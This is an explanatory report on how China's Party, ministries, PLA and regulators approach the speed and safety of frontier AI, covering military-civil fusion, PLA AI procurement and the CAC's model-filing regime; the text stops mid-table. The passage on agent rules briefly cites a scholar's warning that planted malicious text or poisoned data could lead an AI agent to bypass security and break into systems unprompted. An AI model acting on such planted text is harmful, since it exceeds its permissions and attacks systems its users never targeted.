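# China's state and military posture toward the speed and safety of frontier AI

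## Who decides on AI in China, and how their statements can be read

The Chinese Communist Party sets China's policy on artificial intelligence, and government ministries, regulators and the armed forces carry it out. The Party leadership treats advanced AI as a technology that China must obtain quickly, but also as a danger to public order, state security and, in more recent documents, human control over machines. These aims conflict when other countries propose to slow the technology down. In September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower research on the most advanced systems, while Chinese executives and officials, as Halter notes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), said little publicly about the pace. Whether Beijing would join a slowdown depends on who has power over AI and what those people want. It is fairly easy to find out which offices they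 hold, but their intentions have to be inferred mostly from public texts, some of which carry much more authority than others.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In a coordinated slowdown, two or more countries agree to develop frontier AI more slowly. A unilateral pause is a halt or slowdown by one country or company without a matching commitment from rivals. A government that fears loss of control may still refuse a unilateral pause, because it alone would bear the disadvantages.

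### The Party leadership and the civilian ministries

Xi Jinping leads the Party as general secretary. The Politburo, the Party's top governing body, and its smaller Standing Committee sit around him. Party commissions for particular fields come below them, followed by the ministries. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bureaucracy written after the US–China summit of May 2026, Sheehan places real political power with the Party, which works through direct reporting lines and Party committees inside state bodies. The upper levels give direction and approval. Ministries and regulators write almost all the AI rules, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans.

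Instructions can pass down this chain quickly. In April 2025 the Politburo held what the newsletter AI Safety in China described as its first dedicated meeting on AI development and safety since 2018. On 3 June the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) convened its leadership to turn Xi's directives from that meeting into work on infrastructure, large models and technical standards, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s New National System*. But in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April meeting, the researcher Kristy Loke read Xi's approach as combining strong state support with an acceptance that the market delivers the core breakthroughs.

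The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and public AI services. It writes and enforces most binding AI rules, and it runs the registration and testing that a public model must pass before release. The CAC is also unusually close to Xi for a regulator, because it serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that he once chaired and that his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs now.

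The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is largely responsible for funding and coordination. After ChatGPT appeared, China's leaders were alarmed by the size of the American lead and apparently gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries. Sheehan warns that Beijing never announced this role and that outsiders cannot tell how well it works. The NDRC also plans national computing infrastructure and leads AI Plus, the State Council programme to spread AI through industry, government and daily life.

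The Ministry of Science and Technology funds major research projects and advises the leadership on where the science is going. Since 2023 it has served as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body under Ding Xuexiang of the Politburo Standing Committee. MIIT handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. The Foreign Ministry leads AI diplomacy through its arms control department. In Sheehan's experience, the officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power at home, while more powerful officials often don't have the experience or inclination to do so. A friendly meeting with Chinese diplomats is therefore weak evidence of what the CAC or the NDRC would accept.

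### The army and the Ministry of State Security

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the Party's army and answers to the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs. Formally, the Party and the state each have a CMC, but the members are the same. The chairman decides all major questions of national defence under what Party rules call the Chairman Responsibility System. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* traces how Xi built up this system over 13 years. The CMC's work rules are not public, but a Chinese journal article that Snape cites lists the matters that need the chairman's approval, including troop operations, senior appointments, military budgets and the research and development of major weapons. If that list is accurate, any AI weapon or command system large enough to count as major would need Xi's personal consent.

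Few senior officers remain who could argue with Xi. The commission normally has seven members, but by August 2026 it had only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field, as Lim explains in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). Zhang was still the only other member when the Party's Central Committee raised him to the Politburo on 29 October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Lim suggests that Xi may have left the seats vacant for so long because he accepts the damage to readiness in exchange for political reliability, or because he regards the commission as increasingly ceremonial. Snape adds that Xi's reforms had weakened the commission as a source of rival opinion well before the latest purge. The PLA can still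 shape what Xi hears through its reports and technical staff, but a general who favoured faster or slower AI would have almost no formal position from which to argue for it.

The commission oversees an Equipment Development Department and a Science and Technology Committee, which deal with weapons and research. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* lists both as important institutions in military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, firms, people and infrastructure between the civilian economy and the armed forces.

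The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, describes its remit as covering counter-intelligence, political security, some domestic surveillance and foreign intelligence, including cyber-operations. Reforms in 2016 and 2017 moved authority over its local bureaus from provincial governments to the ministry's own hierarchy. The minister, Chen Yixin, was a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province in the 2000s and is a member of the Central Committee.

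The MSS has a narrower role in AI policy itself. Sheehan credits it with testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities, but assigns it no role in licensing or funding models. It probably influences the pace of frontier AI by reporting threats to the leadership and making foreign contacts risky. Its public statements do not always match those of the rest of the state. While Premier Li Qiang was telling foreign executives at the China Development Forum that China was open for business, the ministry posted a warning on social media about espionage by foreign consultancies. Greitens sees either poor coordination or a willingness to contradict other officials in public. In either case, an MSS post should be read primarily as evidence about the ministry, rather than about the state as a whole.

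### Why "AI safety" is ambiguous in translation

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection against accidents and harmful behaviour, and security, meaning protection against enemies and attack. It appears in the Chinese name of the MSS, *Guojia Anquanbu*. English translators have to choose one word, and their choices vary. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think-tank paper on AI *anquan* used "AI Security" in the title, though the paper's account of public worry about AI ranged from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Five years later TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*. Its English title uses "Safety", but its first principles include a commitment to "development and security".

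The choice of word affects how foreigners judge Chinese intentions. In December 2024 the main Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and some Western researchers took it as a sign that Chinese and American developers now feared the same catastrophes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this. It cites a standard the CAC released in March 2025 that lists 31 main risks and puts violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to the standard.

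That is good evidence about priorities in the rules that bind companies, but weaker evidence that Chinese officials care about nothing else. Sheehan agrees that the CAC long concentrated on political content, but finds that over roughly two years it and its subordinate bodies widened their attention to include cyber-attacks, AI agents and psychological harm. The second version of the safety framework, from 2025, devotes significant space to loss of human control. A promise of AI *anquan* in a Chinese text may therefore concern censorship, espionage, runaway systems or all of them, and readers can tell which only from the risks the text lists.

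### Three kinds of speed

The term "AI race" conflates three activities that a state can speed up or slow down separately: developing frontier models, spreading AI through the economy, and fielding AI in the armed forces.

Washington is preoccupied with the race to develop frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* divides the dispute over whether China is in that race into three questions: whether policymakers believe in artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), whether the top laboratories think it feasible soon, and whether investors are putting serious money into it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from March 2026, finds that Chinese developers are rushing to build world-class models but, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, talk less about general intelligence as a turning point in history. Limited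 access to advanced chips also holds them back, and Beijing is partly responsible. After Washington relaxed its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect domestic chipmakers, accepting less computing power for its laboratories in return for self-reliance later.

The state pushes much harder on adoption. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* calls the Chinese strategy "diffusion-forward", meaning that it focuses on how quickly AI can enter production. Factories, cars and phones need cheap models that work, and seldom need the most capable one. Chinese companies offer many of their models as free downloads.

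Military AI is the hardest of these to measure. The PLA has made it a priority, but the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders cannot accurately gauge how far current forces have integrated it, because they lack reliable information. The pace of military AI also does not depend entirely on frontier models. A drone that recognises targets may run on a small specialised model, so the PLA could field many such systems during a freeze on frontier training. Similarly, Beijing could sign a coordinated slowdown on frontier models and keep AI Plus going at full speed. Evidence that China is hurrying in one field therefore does not show that it is hurrying in the others.

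### How much weight each Chinese source carries

*Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025) describes how the Party debates internally and then publishes the result in fixed phrases called *tifa*, which officials repeat word for word to show loyalty. The weight of a public text depends on who approved it. The main sources on AI are listed below, roughly from strongest to weakest.

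1. Party Congress reports, five-year plans and Central Committee decisions. Many leaders have to agree on these, so small changes in wording can carry policy. The drafting of one 2013 decision took 200 days, and it raised the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive".
2. Speeches by Xi, against which the Party checks its other documents, and then remarks by other top leaders. Rank does not guarantee content. In October 2026 Ding Xuexiang told a group of foreign executives and academics that AI needed developing, applying and governing, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). The remark fits almost any policy.
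3. Editorials in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, followed by its "commentator" articles. Both carry views that the Central Committee has approved.
4. Essays by ministers and signed articles in Party journals. Chen Yixin's essay on AI of September 2026, which repeats Xi's formulas, belongs here. Such pieces show a view with standing inside the Party, perhaps one of several.
5. State tabloids such as the *Global Times*.
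6. Scholars writing in their own names, unless a leader later adopts their phrase.

Specialists disagree about some of the steps. Wang treats *People's Daily* articles under the pen name Zhong Sheng as authoritative, if often alarmist, but the China scholar Michael Swaine came to regard them as at best the upper tier of non-authoritative comment, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). The CMC's own newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, has to be treated separately. Year after year, it publishes the position that human commanders keep final authority over AI. Lim takes this as proof of the institution's public commitment, but not of what officers believe.

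Readers who ignore a source's rank can misjudge how much authority a statement carries. In 2016, after president-elect Donald Trump spoke by telephone with Taiwan's president, *The Guardian* ran a headline that China should plan to take Taiwan by force, and attributed the view to "state media". The source was an editorial in the *Global Times*, a commercial newspaper that does not represent the views of even its parent, the *People's Daily*. The editorial did not require any official to act. By contrast, within six weeks of the Politburo's meeting on AI in April 2025, a ministry was organising work in response. Tabloids are still of some use because, as the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project, they indicate the domestic pressure that the government allows and the bounds of acceptable debate.

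Counting words is another common error. Wang rejects the method because a formula's importance depends on its origin, its place in major documents and how widely officials take it up. Many analysts noted that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, and some concluded that security had become more important relative to other goals. Wang also warns that public texts hide the arguments behind them. Officials may therefore disagree bitterly in private about AI risk even when their public statements are consistent.

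### What would count as evidence of speed or restraint

Statements are easy to make, so actions that burden the state are a better test of whether it means them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions that would harm a government politically, reputationally or financially if it failed to follow through. Public commitments can make it harder for a government to change course, while licensing and registration rules impose burdens from the start.

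| Evidence | Pushing for speed | Accepting restraint | Doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | State money and chips go to ever larger frontier training runs | The state withholds money or chips from such runs on safety grounds | Frontier spending levels off while AI Plus and military spending rise |
| Binding rules | Regulators drop tests or exempt leading laboratories | A regulator can halt training or release over dangerous capabilities | Strict content licensing stands beside orders to adopt AI faster |
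| Deployments | Ministries and the PLA put new systems to use before testing ends | Agencies withdraw or delay useful systems because they fail safety tests | Public chatbots wait for approval while the PLA fields its own tools |
| Negotiated commitments | Beijing refuses any limit on its own laboratories | Beijing accepts limits that others can verify | Beijing signs limits on one use of AI and keeps frontier training free |

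Some of these observations are harder to make or interpret than others. The CAC's licensing system burdens Chinese companies, but the CAC built it chiefly to control political content, so its existence is weak evidence of fear of losing control of AI. A rule that stopped a politically harmless model because it could help its user build a weapon, or because it resisted shutdown, would be much stronger evidence. Chip shortages can also be mistaken for caution, when a laboratory trains a smaller model because it cannot buy processors rather than because it or its government has accepted restraint. Military budgets and deployments are mostly secret, so outside observers have to rely on procurement notices and occasional public displays. A verifiable commitment on frontier training would be the clearest signal, since Beijing would be giving up freedom of action where its main rival could see it.

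## Military-civil fusion and the plan for AI-enabled warfare, 2015 to 2022

Chinese leaders have tried since at least the early 1980s to make the civilian economy and the arms industry share technology. Under Deng Xiaoping this was called *junmin jiehe*, or military-civil integration. Xi Jinping's term is *junmin ronghe*, military-civil fusion, though official English translations often keep the older wording. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes mostly disappointing results. State-owned arms makers held on to their monopolies, senior officers kept buying from them, sometimes for corrupt reasons, and most private companies stayed out. Kania and Laskai therefore see Xi's campaign as an attempt to fix a weakness rather than a sign of strength.

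### How fusion became a national strategy

Xi raised fusion to a national strategy in March 2015, in a speech to the PLA's delegates at the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Xinhua (2015) reported that he also wanted supervision, accountability and a legal framework for it. In 2016 the Central Committee, the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly issued an opinion on combining economic and defence development. A commentary in Zhejiang Online (2016) called it the first programmatic document on the subject since the founding of the People's Republic. China Daily's *军民融合发展(jūnmín rónghé fāzhǎn)* (2017) noted that the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 also included the strategy.

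In January 2017 the Politburo created a central commission for fusion, headed by Xi. According to Xinhua's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017), it would make decisions as well as coordinate, and would report to the Politburo and its Standing Committee. Three other members of the Standing Committee became vice-chairs, and the commission held its first full meeting on 20 June, as CCAS's *Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development* records. That October the Party added fusion to the list of strategies in its constitution. Few Chinese policies have had more formal backing, but the need for such a high-ranking commission suggests that some ministries and arms companies were not already cooperating.

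### AI in the 2017 plan and the 2019 white paper

A month after the commission first met, China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan's best-known goal is for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the text concerns civilian uses such as farming, hospitals, courts and factories, and one of its basic principles is that the market should lead.

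In a short section on fusion, the State Council called for regular contact between research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry, and for AI technology to move both ways between civilian and military use. It wanted AI to support command and decision-making, war-gaming and defence equipment. It also wanted civilian researchers to take on major defence projects, and both sectors to share technical standards and research platforms. The section contains no budget, deadline or named weapon. Local governments had to supply the detail, as Tianjin did in its *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*, which CSET has translated.

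The plan also lists risks from AI, including lost jobs, invasions of privacy, and disturbance to social stability and international relations. The State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and aimed to have an initial capacity to assess and control AI security by 2025. These passages apply to AI in general, and the section on military-civil fusion adds no separate limits for the armed forces.

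Two years later, the State Council Information Office's defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), discussed AI in a passage on growing military competition. The government wrote that countries were applying AI, quantum information and big data to military use ever faster, and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, faced a widening technological gap and "still lags far behind" the world's leading militaries. The danger it identified was technological surprise by a rival. The government has reasons to play down Chinese strength in a white paper written for foreign readers, but the same fear appears throughout writing for domestic readers, and it gives China a reason to move quickly.

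### What PLA theorists mean by intelligentized warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gives units modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them through networks and precise sensors. Intelligentization, the AI phase, uses machines to interpret sensor data, help choose a response and, increasingly, act. In his speech to the Party Congress in October 2017, Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*.

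The order did not specify what intelligentization would involve. Bassler and Noon (2021) noted in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that four years later the PLA still had neither an agreed definition of the term nor a formal plan. Theorists shared a hope of "leapfrog development", in which a military that trails in older kinds of equipment overtakes its rivals by mastering a new kind first, and one of them suggested that *Star Wars* would become real.

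*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy 2021), a CSET study of the PLA's adoption of AI, describes more sober plans for "ubiquitous networks" that shorten the time between seeing a target, judging it and acting. Two PLA analysts expected combat time to be counted in seconds. If so, a commander who waits for staff officers to read every report will lose to one whose software sorts them, and at the extreme machines will fight machines. Theorists also concluded that blinding sensors and cutting links can defeat an enemy this dependent on data, and they hoped to defeat the United States this way. The PLA was building the same kind of network, and Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell how it intended to protect its own.

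Some PLA officers and researchers had concerns about military AI. In 2021, three PLA researchers responded to reports that a Turkish drone had attacked a person in Libya without human direction. They wrote that fully autonomous weapons lacked moral responsibility and threatened international peace. Earlier CSET research found PLA officers and defence engineers worried that AI could weaken Chinese air defences, expose command systems to attack or leave too little time to respond to one. Others thought faster combat would make automation unavoidable. Those who raised concerns wrote as individuals about weapons and crises between states, so their work is only modest evidence of support for slowing general-purpose AI. It does show that some people in the PLA were worried about AI well before the Party leadership began to speak about frontier risks.

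### How a civilian technique reaches the PLA

Object recognition illustrates how civilian research can lead to a weapon. Civilian computer scientists developed programs that find objects in photographs, such as the publicly available YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). By 2021 PLA units and defence engineers had published papers in which such programs recognised military targets with more than 80 percent accuracy. The buyer and the supplier turn a technique like this into equipment in roughly the following steps.

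1. A PLA unit, military academy or state-owned arms maker publishes a requirement or an inquiry. This tells suppliers what it lacks, for instance software that detects targets at sea.
2. The buyer invites bids or, less often, chooses a single vendor. Between April and November 2020, the notices that CSET collected included 17,239 awards after bidding and 3,847 to a sole source.
3. The supplier must hold the right clearances. Work on advanced weapons requires a state certificate, and sensitive projects bring secrecy rules as well. CNAS cites a cost of up to 1 million yuan (about $141,000) for the necessary licences and a wait that can last years. Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, do not qualify, though officials may make exceptions.
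4. A university or company adapts the technique to military conditions and data. Harbin Engineering University, for example, won several contracts for recognising targets under water. Data can hold up this step, because the PLA has little combat experience and has struggled to obtain some kinds, such as the radar signatures of foreign equipment.
5. The buyer builds the result into a drone, satellite, ship or command system. State-owned arms makers often do this, buying components from smaller companies and delivering the finished system.

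Public records cover the first four steps much better than the last. A contract award shows that a buyer wanted something and probably received it, but seldom shows whether soldiers use it or whether it works in combat.

The state tries to make the route easier with money. CNAS counted more than 35 investment funds dedicated to fusion since 2015, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion. That is far more than the budget of any comparable American body, but it is a poor measure of how much money reached new technology. Some funds did not spend what they raised or claimed more than they had, and some may have passed money back to the state-owned arms companies that the policy was supposed to expose to competition. The Central Military Commission also set up a small "rapid-response" group in Shenzhen to find commercial technology, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does in Silicon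 Valley.

Chinese universities have closer and older ties to the military than most private companies do. Seven of them, including Harbin Engineering University, are known as the "seven sons of national defence". They have served the military for decades, and MIIT administers all seven. Several hundred more universities receive military funding, teach military students, do defence research or run laboratories for the military. Tsinghua, one of the country's leading universities, does classified research. An American laboratory therefore has more reason to ask about military links when it works with a Chinese university than when it works with an ordinary Chinese software company.

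### What the PLA was buying in 2020

*Harnessed Lightning* remains the fullest public account of military AI purchasing before large language models arrived. It sampled 66,207 procurement records published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to armed drones. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the contract names for 14 keywords, including "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as education contracts that matched "learning", which left 343, or 1.9 percent of the public equipment contracts.

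| Use | Contracts | Examples of what buyers ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | Communications for drone swarms, underwater vehicles |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | Satellite image analysis, processing of foreign-language text |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | Fault detection, automatic ordering of ammunition |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | Sorting of online opinion, radar and radio jamming |
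| Simulation and training | 22 | Flight simulation, war games |
| Command and control | 15 | Decision software for battalion and company commanders |
| Target recognition | 14 | Detection of ships and other targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | Contracts too vague to classify |

The state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation placed 82 of the orders, more than any branch of the PLA. The Strategic Support Force, which then ran space, cyber and electronic warfare, placed 65, the ground force 58 and the navy 51. Few of the orders were for command, although faster decisions are central to the theory of intelligentized warfare. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most important command projects are probably classified.

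The team identified 273 suppliers, of which 166, or 61 percent, were private companies. About a quarter were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises, and 9 percent were universities. Two-thirds of the private companies had started up since 2010, and most had fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital. No supplier won more than four contracts. Such companies were too small to train frontier models, and the average contract with a published price was worth about $240,000, so a freeze on frontier training in 2020 would have affected almost none of these purchases.

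These numbers have limits. Sellers attach the word "intelligent" to almost anything, including an alarm bought for about $1,300 in one of the sampled contracts, and secrecy hides the largest programmes. The study's estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI is less reliable than the contract count, because it assumes that AI's share of an estimated $86 billion equipment budget matches its share of contracts, about 1.9 percent. Fedasiuk and colleagues regard the estimate as a floor because it excludes research and secret projects, but it overstates ordinary AI purchases if AI contracts are cheaper than average.

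The records also show reliance on foreign hardware. PLA units and arms makers bought systems containing processors from the American companies Nvidia and Xilinx, sometimes through intermediaries. Only 8 percent of the identified suppliers were on American export-control or sanctions lists. Later sections cover the controls that followed and the PLA's purchases of large models since 2023.

### Is every Chinese AI company an arm of the military?

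Senior officials in the first Trump administration came close to saying so. Vice President Mike Pence said in 2019 that companies in China, including private and foreign ones, "must share their technologies with the Chinese military" by law. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the same of companies and researchers in January 2020. General Joseph Dunford, then the top American military officer, warned that Google's work in China could benefit the PLA even if its partners were civilian. The practical argument was that fusion removes the barrier between the civilian and military sectors, so an American partner can never be sure where its technology will end up. The CNAS team accepted in Defense One (2021) that Chinese companies had on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.

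The legal part of this case is weak. CNAS found no statute that requires companies to take part in fusion. The investor Peter Thiel had cited a constitutional amendment as requiring it, but he seems to have meant the Party's constitution, which binds only Party members. Legislators had a draft fusion law by the autumn of 2018 but made little progress with it over the next two years, while Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law was holding the policy back. The National Security Law of 2015 does oblige citizens and companies to safeguard national security, and the National Intelligence Law and the Cybersecurity Law contain similarly open-ended obligations, but CNAS considers these obligations too vague to support a working system of compulsory technology transfer.

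CNAS concedes that the Party can obtain a particular technology without any law, and that a Chinese company is much less able than an American one to resist in court or in the press. But it argues that coercion works for seizing one invention and works badly for building weapons with thousands of suppliers, who have to cooperate willingly. Companies also find ways to stall. When the CAC asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi first resisted and then handed it over as paper printouts.

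Participation was also low. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in supporting roles, up from under 1 percent in 2010. CSET found that private companies supplied most of the PLA's AI equipment. Together, the two studies suggest that around 2020 a small share of private companies made up most of the military's suppliers.

The 2 percent figure covers high-tech companies of every kind, and AI companies may well have been more involved than the rest. CNAS warns that a lack of evidence about a company's military work does not prove there is none. The largest companies had at least some contact with the military. Baidu shared a laboratory with a state-owned defence electronics group whose work reportedly included AI for command. Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek both helped organise a military contest in machine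 reading. Alibaba's cloud business apparently supported data centres for fusion projects, while Huawei did research with a PLA university. These companies risked losing foreign customers and investors, which gave them a reason to keep such work small or quiet.

In practice, therefore, not every Chinese AI company was an arm of the military, though the Party could call on almost any of them if it wanted something badly enough. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, still told a US congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States. The Party's power over companies worries Washington, but it could also help Beijing carry out a slowdown if it agreed to one, because a leadership that can make a laboratory hand over its technology can probably make it stop training a model. This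 possibility was largely absent from the American debate of those years.

### Why the phrase faded

Beijing began to say less about military-civil fusion in early 2020. Defense One described the strategy as having gone into "stealth mode", partly because of American criticism. Ho's *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* noted that Premier Li Keqiang's annual work report had left fusion out after mentioning it every year since 2014. The phrase "military-civil fusion" was also missing from the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. Liza Tobin, China director at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China in *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) that Washington had made the term "radioactive".

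Military-civil fusion continued under another name. The Party's communiqué on the 2021–25 plan called for an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", according to Janes' *China to deepen civil-military fusion in 14th Five-Year Plan*. In remarks to military delegates in March 2023, collected in *习近平论强军兴军* ("Xi Jinping on Strengthening the Military"), Xi said this required the country to merge its strategic planning, resources and forces, and to make better use of national laboratories. IDSA's *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals* treats the new phrase as the successor to fusion, so a decline in the use of the old term would not mean that China was giving up the policy.

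The five-year plan that began in 2026 again has a section on military-civil fusion. Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* points out that, for the first time under Xi, it covers how the military submits its requirements, the first step in moving technology from the laboratory to the military. Controlling spending also remains a problem. Mei (2026) reported for Xinhua that in March 2026 Xi told military delegates to watch closely where funds went and to tighten control of major projects. He had asked the same audience for supervision and accountability eleven years earlier.

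## How China licenses AI models, 2021 to 2026

In 2020, the PLA's suppliers sold AI to military buyers under contract. Public chatbots in China come under separate rules, which the CAC and other regulators have extended almost every year since 2021. Their main tool is model filing, the CAC's registration and testing of public models. The Chinese term, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and in other fields it often requires little more than notifying an office. But generative AI companies wait for a filing number before they open a service to the public, so filing works as a licence.

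### The rules in the order they took effect

Regulators began with recommendation algorithms, the software that selects what people see. The CAC approved rules for them in late 2021, and the rules took effect in March 2022. They cover news feeds, short-video apps, search rankings and online shops, according to the law firm Han Kun's survey of Chinese AI regulation, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Providers must let users switch personalisation off, and may not use a customer's habits to set unfair prices. A provider whose algorithm has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must also file it and assess its security. CAC rules from 2018 define that phrase by type of service, such as forums, chat groups and short video, so being small does not exempt a company. Providers must now also file chatbots that fit this description.

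Rules on synthetic media, which regulators had signed days before ChatGPT appeared, took effect in January 2023. They cover software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people. Han Kun notes that the filing duty applies to companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service.

China's regulators responded to ChatGPT with the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Providers are responsible for what their models produce, must train on lawfully obtained data and must uphold "core socialist values". Services that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with regulators. Since September 2025, separate measures have required AI-generated content to carry visible labels for users and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

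The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a clause on AI that commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The clause sets aims for the government and creates no new licence.

Regulators also issued measures in 2026 on human-like services, such as AI companions. In December 2025, the CAC had proposed in a draft that providers remind users to pause after two hours and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. It also proposed safety assessments for services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

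Rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, are less settled. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued an opinion on agents, which sets policy but carries no penalties of its own. In October the Party's cyberspace commission published a five-year plan that calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and human-like services. Zhao Jingwu (2026), a law scholar at Beihang University, explains in the Legal Daily article *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* why the existing rules fit agents badly. They put most duties on developers and providers, but an agent can also do harm because a user gave it too many permissions or because a stranger planted malicious text on a page it read. Zhao wants each party's duties to match its actual control over the risk. He also warns that poisoned data could lead an agent to bypass security and break into computer systems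 without anyone ordering it to.

MIIT has moved faster on devices. On 6 November 2026 it published a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. According to Xinhua, the notice requires risk assessment and more detailed testing before these devices may connect to the network. If a manufacturer wants to upgrade an agent on devices already in use, experts must evaluate the plan first.

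### Where the general AI law stands

China has no general AI law as of December 2026. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature, but no draft reached it. The State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation for AI's "healthy development". The legislature's Standing Committee published a more cautious plan the same day. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) reports that the committee's plan lists this legislation among preparatory projects, which officials research and draft but the committee reviews only if circumstances allow.

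Officials have since repeated the promise. In July an NDRC spokesman said the agency would speed up the law while letting AI, like a fine horse, run both fast and steadily, according to TMTPost. On 3 November another NDRC official promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, together with rules on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China had no national AI statute. When the Standing Committee ended a session on 6 November, it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

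Cities and provinces are legislating in the meantime, and Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents their work as a trial run for national safety rules. The delay probably partly suits the regulators, because ministries can revise interim measures in months, while a statute would force them to settle disputes over liability and who is in charge.

### Taking a chatbot through filing

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a text chatbot called Lantern and wants to offer it to the Chinese public. The company first fills out an application form about the model's design, its training data and the computing resources used to train it. It attaches a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for data labelers, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions.

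The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, so applicants have little reason to ignore it. The drafters included the Ministry of Public Security's research institute, Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, so the companies helped write the tests for their own models.

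Lantern's engineers start with the training data. They sample each source before collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". They sample again after collection. If they use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, they must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion. They then filter all the data and check what is left.

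Next they build the test materials. The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries and weekly updates. The main question bank needs at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks in the standard, which range from subversion to privacy violations and unreliable medical answers. Two more banks need at least 500 questions each, one for questions the model should refuse and one for questions it should answer. Many questions in the second bank concern sensitive subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making Lantern refuse every question about politics.

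The table gives the minimum samples, the pass marks and a set of invented results for Lantern.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Lantern's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean | 3,870 clean (96.75%), pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% clean | 98.3% clean, pass |
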